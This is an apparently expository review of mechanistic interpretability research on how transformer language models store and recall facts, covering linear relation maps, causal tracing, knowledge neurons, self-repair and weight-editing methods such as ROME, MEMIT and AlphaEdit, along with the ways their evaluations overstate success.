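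Simple addition cannot always single out the right answer. Canberra and Sydney are both cities strongly connected with Australia, so heads that raise cities and heads that raise facts about Australia would raise both. To name the capital, a model needs some contribution that separates capitals from other large cities. This problem was extreme in the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues, because every relation drew its answers from the same attributes, so the relation alone did not make any answer more likely. These models instead select one part of the subject's vector. When the researchers altered the part that encoded one attribute, the answer for the matching relation changed, while the answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

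How heads combine the subject and the relation can also change with model size. In Pythia 2.8B, relation heads raise the scores of much the same sports for every athlete. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation words but still raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. They suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head raised the scores of a consistent set of sports regardless of the athlete. The larger model had therefore combined some subject information with the relation before either reached the last position. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated mechanisms, and they warn that splitting contributions by position could mislead in longer prompts, where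 information can move between more positions.

### One linear map for each relation

If its attention weights stay fixed, a head simply multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix. The whole path from that vector to the answer also passes through MLP layers and changing attention weights, so it need not be linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could nevertheless approximate it:

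o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the last token of the subject in some intermediate layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. For example, the same W and b apply to every musician when the relation is which instrument someone plays.

To estimate W, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how much the model's final vector, o, changes when s changes slightly. If raising one entry of s by 0.01 raises an entry of o by 0.03, the rate of change is 3. The table of these rates for every pair of entries is the Jacobian, J. They averaged J over eight example subjects to get W, and averaged o − Js over the same examples to get b. These estimates understated how much o changes from subject to subject, so they multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. The method does not train a probe, since every number comes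 from the model's own computation.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps on 47 relations, using subjects outside the eight examples, and measured how often a map's top token matched the model's. In GPT-J, the match rate exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of the relations, and they report a robust fit for 48 per cent. They tested only facts that the model completed correctly and checked only the first token of each answer. Maps that started from the name's input vector did worse, as expected if the early layers have to add the facts first.

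Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. GPT-J completes a prompt about Miles Davis with "trumpet" and one about Cat Stevens with "guitar". The researchers used an approximate inverse of W to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change to produce "guitar", and made that change inside the model. For the relations they compared in detail, such edits worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other subject.

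The approximation fails for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6 per cent of those answers. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one layer, and that it may work out the answer over several layers. The subject's vector may still contain the fact when the linear map fails, because eight examples may be too few to find it. The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues, which had more examples per relation, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 for facts about companies.

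Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to read vectors in prompts where GPT-J gives a wrong answer. They wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in only 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54 per cent. The model had often retrieved the right attribute at the subject's name, even though it then repeated the false one.

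### Why some relations decode linearly

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), reports a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for the capitals of countries, but 7.5 per cent for the fathers of famous people. Rohweder and colleagues wanted to know whether such differences come from the relation or from how the model represents the subject, so they tried to predict them without using the relation.

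The researchers placed subjects in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and averaged the Jacobians for several subjects of the same type. Applying this average to one subject's vector ranks the words that the model is ready to produce about that subject. They then checked how high the answer to each question ranked. Over 28 relations, how high the answer typically ranked had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear map (1 would mean that both put the relations in the same order). They conclude that a relation is easy to decode linearly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before any question is asked.

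The number of possible answers also matters. The map for the gender of a first name did better than predicted, probably because it has only two possible answers. The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where nearly every subject has a different answer, did worse than predicted. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that the maps work better when the subject and the answer often appear together in the training text. In OLMo's training text, the number of documents containing both had a correlation of 0.46 with the map's accuracy, lower than the neutral prompt's correlation. According to a 2026 study by Valer and colleagues, which Rohweder and colleagues also cite, the wording of the relation matters too.

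The correlation was weaker in six other models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69, and in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B the ordinary logit lens predicted the map's accuracy better. The method was also a weak predictor for individual facts, with a median correlation of 0.24 within a relation. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset, which they took from Hernandez and colleagues. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's answer began with "University", so a map could match it without identifying the institution. Some names also triggered associations unrelated to the person. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

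Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each term of the linear map contributes, which bears on the problem of Canberra and Sydney. The term βWs depends on the subject, while b does not. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo named both cities correctly for all 22, and the map for capitals gave the right answer for 12. When they replaced its βWs with the one from the map for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. With b alone it named none. Putting the βWs for capitals into the map for largest cities reduced the number of correct answers from 12 to 8. In this approximation, b mostly supplies the relation and βWs mostly supplies the country, and their sum can separate the capital from the largest city. This supports the additive account, but only for a map that missed almost half of the answers the model got right.

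### Simple recall and the "global workspace" in Claude

In a larger Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also averaged Jacobians, but over a thousand varied prompts instead of examples of one relation. In each layer, this gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and adding it tends to make the model produce that token now or later in the text. They compare the small set of these directions active at any moment to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for information that many separate processes in the brain can use.

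In an experiment on factual recall, they gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in a band of middle layers. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength, and it worked best for countries. When the swap works, several kinds of question are using the same representation of the subject, as they do in the smaller models.

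However, recalling a single fact does not seem to require the workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, lists simple recall among the abilities that do not involve it. When the researchers removed the workspace's most active contents, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This is consistent with the experiment with France and China, because removing the direction for "France" leaves the rest of the country's vector in place, whereas the exchange adds information about a different country that later components can use.

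Gurnee and colleagues also left in place the directions for the ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to test the model's reasoning and not its ability to output a word. For a question about the capital of France, those tokens would normally include "Paris". The experiment therefore suggests that simple recall can work without the other active concepts, but it does not test whether the extracted attribute itself passes through the workspace before the output.

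## Whether a fact is stored in a particular place

The vector at the end of a name gains attributes as it passes through the layers, but we can't tell from this which weights add a given attribute. The location of the Space Needle could be stored in the weights of a single MLP layer or spread across several layers. Researchers have tried to find out by restoring, removing and editing parts of models, but their results point to different places.

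### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that matter most for a fact. They run the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
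2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one vector with its saved copy. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the replaced vector is

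IE = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 0.30.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of this test over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring the single vector at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model forms its answer there.

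Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They concluded that each middle MLP layer adds remembered properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the total to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. They also edited facts by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Averaged over many facts, the edits carried over to new wordings best when that layer was one of the middle ones.

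Individual facts vary more than the averages suggest. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL using three wordings, and the strongest effect was at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. They report only a few such cases. But rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a trace that changes with the wording cannot simply show where the fact is stored.

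### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for something smaller than a layer. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For each MLP neuron, they calculated how the probability of the right answer changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, w. If P(z) is the probability when the activation is z, the neuron's score is

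w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

The score is therefore how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron alone were switched off. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of a fact and called them knowledge neurons.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. This average is little evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average for each relation was between two and five. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The reduction is partly a result of how they selected the neurons, since a high score already means that switching the neuron off makes the right answer less probable. Better evidence comes from sentences they collected from the web,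 where the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), and 0.019 when it contained only the subject.

The main criticism is that the method also finds neurons for things that aren't facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammatical number in BERT and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron reduced the probability of other plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

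Suppression also changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Dai and colleagues replaced BERT's answer with a chosen new one in 34 per cent of attempts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", since a pattern that links Ireland to Dublin is still a stored association. But their results do show that a neuron can influence an answer without determining it.

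Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where BERT forms its answer, whereas Meng and colleagues found their strongest MLP effects at the subject's name. This may be why the first study points to the top layers and the second to the middle ones.

### Tracing results do not predict where edits work

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing effect and edit success only as averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers and separately edited it at each of nine layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' weight-editing method. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation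 between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. The gain may have been small partly because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though there was much more variation left to explain. The tracing effect was most clearly related to edit success in a task of little practical use, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer when the subject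 was corrupted with noise, as it is in causal tracing.

Tracing and editing can both succeed at a layer that does not store the fact. Suppose that only layer 5 adds "Seattle" to the vector for the Space Needle, and that layers 6 to 15 store nothing about the landmark. Restoring the vector after layer 5, 10 or 15 would bring the answer back each time, because the residual stream carries forward what layer 5 added. An edit at layer 12 could still change the answer to "Rome" if it added a strong enough signal for Rome. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows the search, since each output contains just what that layer added, but an MLP layer can also rework information that an earlier layer retrieved.

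The result of Hase and colleagues undermines the common practice of editing a component and treating success as proof that the fact was stored there. It does not show that causal tracing is wrong or that MLP layers store no facts. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They add that this would be surprising, because arbitrarily swapping a model's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, based on a study that found the order of layers could change with little effect.

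### Which layers a fact needs

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. It uses 2,000 facts for each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

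The first operation, lock, stops processing the name at a chosen layer by copying the name's vectors from that layer into all later ones. The model processes the rest of the prompt as normal. If it still answers "German", the name needs no processing beyond that layer. The earliest such layer is layer 9 in the Merkel example. The average was 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, although for some facts it was layer 15 or 20.

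The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some layers before that point. The researchers also run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". They then pass Merkel's vectors only through a selected set of layers, and give every layer in between the vectors for Gates. If the answer is still "German", the layers in between were not needed. The search always tries the longest jump first. For Merkel, jumping from the input to layer 5 fails, and the model answers "English". Jumping to layer 4 works, and from there the next jump reaches layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set of layers a minimal path.

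Minimal paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input vector as one step. Two thirds of the paths in LLaMA were an unbroken run of the earliest layers. The other third skipped at least one layer, as did 79 per cent of the paths in Qwen.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different path for the same fact in 80 per cent of cases in LLaMA and 83 per cent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked.

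No single finished vector holds everything the model needs, either. In LLaMA, the researchers gave all later layers the vector from the end of the minimal path, but gave the earlier layers the vectors for Gates or another substitute. The model then got 44.5 per cent of the facts wrong. Other positions in the prompt must have been using information from the name before the model had finished processing it.

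Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across several layers, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that several layers have to process the name. They acknowledge that a layer on the path might retrieve part of the fact, prepare the vector for a later layer to do so, or put the result into a usable form. They add that the alternative paths might be leftovers from training that the model does not use in ordinary runs. The position of these paths also depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a held copy of Merkel's vector in place of Gates's, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended near layer 18 instead of 14.

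They suggest an explanation for the result of Hase and colleagues: an edit works when it changes a necessary stage of the processing, whether or not that stage stores the fact. They did not run edits to test this, and the existing evidence fits it only partly. ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, whereas the minimal paths in LLaMA and Qwen usually end in the first quarter of the model. Unless GPT-J is very different from those models, edits also work at layers that are not needed to recall the fact.

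Hase and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that an edit overrides whatever the other layers have added. One case from Benz and colleagues is some evidence for this. In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens first shows a word connected with South Africa as Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24. A direct test would find the minimal path for each fact, then edit the fact both on and off that path in the same model.

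### When other components compensate

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret experiments that remove a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how far the score falls when they replace that output with outputs from other prompts. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. It was smaller for most prompts and layers.

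When a layer's output was replaced, later layers made up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 2 to the score of "Seattle" would reduce the score by only 0.6. A researcher who looked only at that drop would greatly underestimate how much the layer normally contributes.

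McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that removing a component can have no effect for opposite reasons. The model's output is y = x + f, where x is the component under study and f is a later one. In the first case, f is zero while x is present, so x supplies the whole output, but f supplies the same value when x is removed. In the second case, f always equals −x, so y is always zero and x contributes nothing to it. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, so researchers have to measure the later components before and after the removal to tell them apart.

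This kind of cancellation also happens in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-2 does not show the effect, so findings about storage in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models in this respect. The measurements used general text, not factual recall. Still, if the next layer may undo part of an output, finding "Seattle" in one layer's output does not show that it stays in the residual stream.

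### Storing, reading and changing a fact

Where a model stores a fact, where the fact becomes readable and where an edit can change it are separate questions. Causal tracing and the lock operation mainly show where the fact becomes readable, because they detect when a vector carries enough information for the answer. A successful edit shows where the fact can be changed. Neither kind of evidence establishes which weights the information came from.

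Being able to read a fact from a vector shows that the fact is stored there when no layer has acted yet, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer models with trainable vectors. In a large language model, several layers have usually contributed by the time "German" can be read at the end of "Angela Merkel", and any of them could have supplied part of the fact.

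## What happens when a stored fact is edited

Knowledge editing changes a small set of weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. Developers could use it to correct or update a model without retraining it. It also helps researchers study recall, because an edit that behaves like a learned fact would suggest that they have found the right part of the mechanism. Reported success rates in early tests were close to 100 per cent, but success is much rarer when the model has to write its answer freely. Many edited models also give the new answer to questions that should rule it out.

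### Deriving the edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, changes W, the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. Its key k is the whole list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, whereas in the account of MLP layers as memories, each neuron had its own key. The matching value is Wk, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream at that token. ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ chosen so that Ŵk = v*, where v* is a vector that leads the model to the new answer.

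Many matrices meet this condition, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs what the layer already stores. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, ROME minimises

‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v*

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the existing pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The extra condition brings in an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), so that ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

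(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and setting the result equal to v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The whole edit is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The added matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row. The column, v* − Wk, is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The row determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the output for each input. Nobody has a list of the keys stored during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

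The vector k is the average of the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. Gradient descent finds v* by adjusting the layer's output at the subject's last token, with the weights fixed, until the model predicts the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a", so that the Eiffel Tower, for example, remains a tower. Apart from this penalty, v* can be any vector that produces the new answer.

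In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), the difference v* − Wk is (−1, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1. The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Subject's key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |
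| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The second subject receives 0.6 of the change because its key has a dot product of 0.6 with k. This unintended change could alter what the model says about that subject.

The matrix C can reduce such side effects. Suppose that keys like (0.6, 0.8) are common, so that C is ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it. The second subject then receives only about 0.09 times the change. But a subject with the key (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the common direction, receives about 1.18 times the change instead of 0.8 times. ROME therefore reduces side effects on inputs that are common in the Wikipedia sample but can increase them on rare ones.

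### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their benchmark of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. A second score makes the same comparison with other wordings of the prompt. The third, often called specificity, covers similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and measures how often the old answer is more probable than the new one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 per cent for efficacy, 96.4 per cent for other wordings and 75.4 per cent for specificity, which was 78.1 per cent before editing.

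These scores compare only the probabilities of the new and old answers. An edit that gives the new answer a probability of 0.03 and the old one 0.02 counts as a success even if the model would write something else. The other common benchmark, zsRE, consists of real questions and usually checks whether the new answer is the model's top prediction.

### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, describe, calculates many edits together. The change to one layer is

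Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the edited subjects, and each column of R is the difference between the wanted and current outputs for one subject. C₀ is the estimate of the existing keys, multiplied by a large weight. MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones instead of forcing an exact fit to the new values.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits from zsRE, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7 per cent of cases, compared with 21.0 per cent after ROME made the same edits one after another. Accuracy on unrelated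 questions was 27.0 per cent before editing, 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME.

Updates in real use would arrive over time, and MEMIT does much worse when it has to make edits in sequence. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed for this case, restricts each change to directions that existing facts do not use. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and builds a projection matrix P, which removes from any vector the part that overlaps with those keys. Because PK₀ = 0,

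(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for those facts stays the same however large Δ is. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is the key to preserve. Projecting k gives (0.64, −0.48). If one ignores a term that keeps the change small, the edit multiplies the difference (−1, 1) by the row (1, −0.75). The edited subject still receives the whole change, and the second subject receives 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

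In a real model few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys' total activity along it is below a small threshold. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. After AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9 per cent of CounterFact facts, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 per cent with MEMIT, so AlphaEdit did less damage but still changed the preferred answer for many unedited subjects.

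Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures for efficacy and specificity as the original paper. When they extended the test to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit has a limited number of free directions and calculates them only once, before the first edit. Its advantage also varied across newer model families, and long runs of edits weakened the models' general abilities and their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

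### Free answers to real questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing can correct errors that models actually make. They assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, selected those that a model got wrong, edited the model to give the right answer, and asked again. Across six methods, the edited Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5 per cent of these questions correctly. Edits score about 96 per cent under the protocol of earlier studies.

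Harder questions explain little of the gap, since the older protocol gives high scores to the same edits on the same questions. These are the percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat, where the last column is for 1,000 edits in sequence:

| Method | Older protocol | Free answers | Free answers after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
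| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

One cause is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct preceding words before the model predicts each next word. The correct answer to one question, for example, is "Horacio Coppola". If the edited model began with "Juan", the test would replace this with "Horacio" before the model predicted the next word. The model could then produce "Coppola" and get half the credit, whereas in ordinary use it would have to continue from "Juan".

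The other main cause is that the older protocol truncates the model's answer to the length of the correct one, which hides anything after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. In another answer, the model correctly began with "April 1st" but then wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

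Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each cause separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. With a task instruction before the question, removing teacher forcing reduced ROME's score from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent. Under stricter marking, letting the model decide when to stop reduced the score from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent. For ROME, truncation hid more failures than teacher forcing did. The failures hidden by truncation are not necessarily failures of recall, because a model that gives the right name and then repeats it has retrieved the edited answer. ROME chooses v* only to make the answer probable and does not teach the model to stop afterwards.

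The collapse under sequential editing is harder to explain away. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average score across all methods and three models was 9.3 per cent, or about 3 per cent excluding fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT also scored close to zero under the lenient older protocol in most of these tests, so the new answers were mostly gone. In a further test on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30 per cent on that model at any batch size. These tests did not include AlphaEdit.

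### Negated questions

A model that had learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used this kind of prompt to test nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted how often the edited answer followed both the plain and the negated prompt. In a separate test, they asked the model whether the edited statement was true or false. The results for MEMIT, in per cent, are typical:

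| Dataset | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, negated | Qwen2.5, plain | Qwen2.5, negated | Qwen2.5, judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

On the first three datasets, all nine methods made Llama 3 give the edited answer to more than half of the negated prompts. In the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues edited in negated statements, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English. MEMIT then made Llama 3 give the rejected answer to 81.5 per cent of the plain prompts from Multi-CounterFact. They conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the answer, largely regardless of the words in between.

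The paper's broad conclusion omits an exception, the Wiki-Counterfact dataset. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts, although most edits succeeded on the plain prompt. Changing an MLP layer therefore does not inevitably make a model repeat the edited answer after a negation. The main results also lack a comparison with the unedited models. If Llama 3 often completed "is not" with "French" before the edit, its poor handling of negation would be part of the problem.

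The true-or-false test does not depend on negation. Each statement repeats what the researchers edited in, so the right answer is always "true". After MEMIT edits, however, Qwen2.5 answered "true" for fewer than half of the statements in every dataset. It often completed a sentence with the new answer but then did not answer "true" when tested on the same sentence.

### Too much attention to the edited subject

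An edit can also interfere with other facts about the same subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in GPT-J with 1,683 facts. On questions about the subject's other attributes, the true answer was more probable than the edited one 79.7 per cent of the time before editing, and 11.9 per cent of the time after a single ROME edit.

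The usual specificity test misses this failure because its prompts do not mention the edited subject. On those prompts, the score fell only from 82.4 to 79.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues added the edited statement before the same kind of prompt, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", and the score fell from 62.0 to 30.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the middle and upper layers, where extraction normally takes place. After an edit, some heads at the last position attend far more strongly to the end of the subject's name. The more they did so, the more probable the edited answer became. To test whether this was a cause, the researchers copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten neighbouring layers of the edited one. The probability of the wrongly repeated answer fell by 54 per cent on one of the two tasks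 and by 90 per cent on the other. Penalising such attention changes during editing also reduced the failures, while barely affecting the success of the edits.

This fits the additive account of recall, in which the subject and the question each raise the scores of some candidates. If an edit makes one attribute far stronger than the rest, "New York" can outscore every colour even when the question asks for a colour. The same imbalance could explain the failures with negation, since "is not" would have to offset an equally large increase in the score of "English". Nobody has yet tested whether restoring the original attention also fixes the failures on negated prompts.

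### Consequences of an edited fact

An edit changes the answer to one question but does not directly change the other facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, it should also place the tower in the United States and say that visitors from Paris must cross an ocean. Meng and colleagues found that an edit made with ROME does not carry over even to the reverse statement, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

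Some consequences do appear in longer text. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and elsewhere that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Both claims are false, though they fit a career in medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that a model will make up plausible facts like these even when an edit succeeds, so correcting one error can introduce others.

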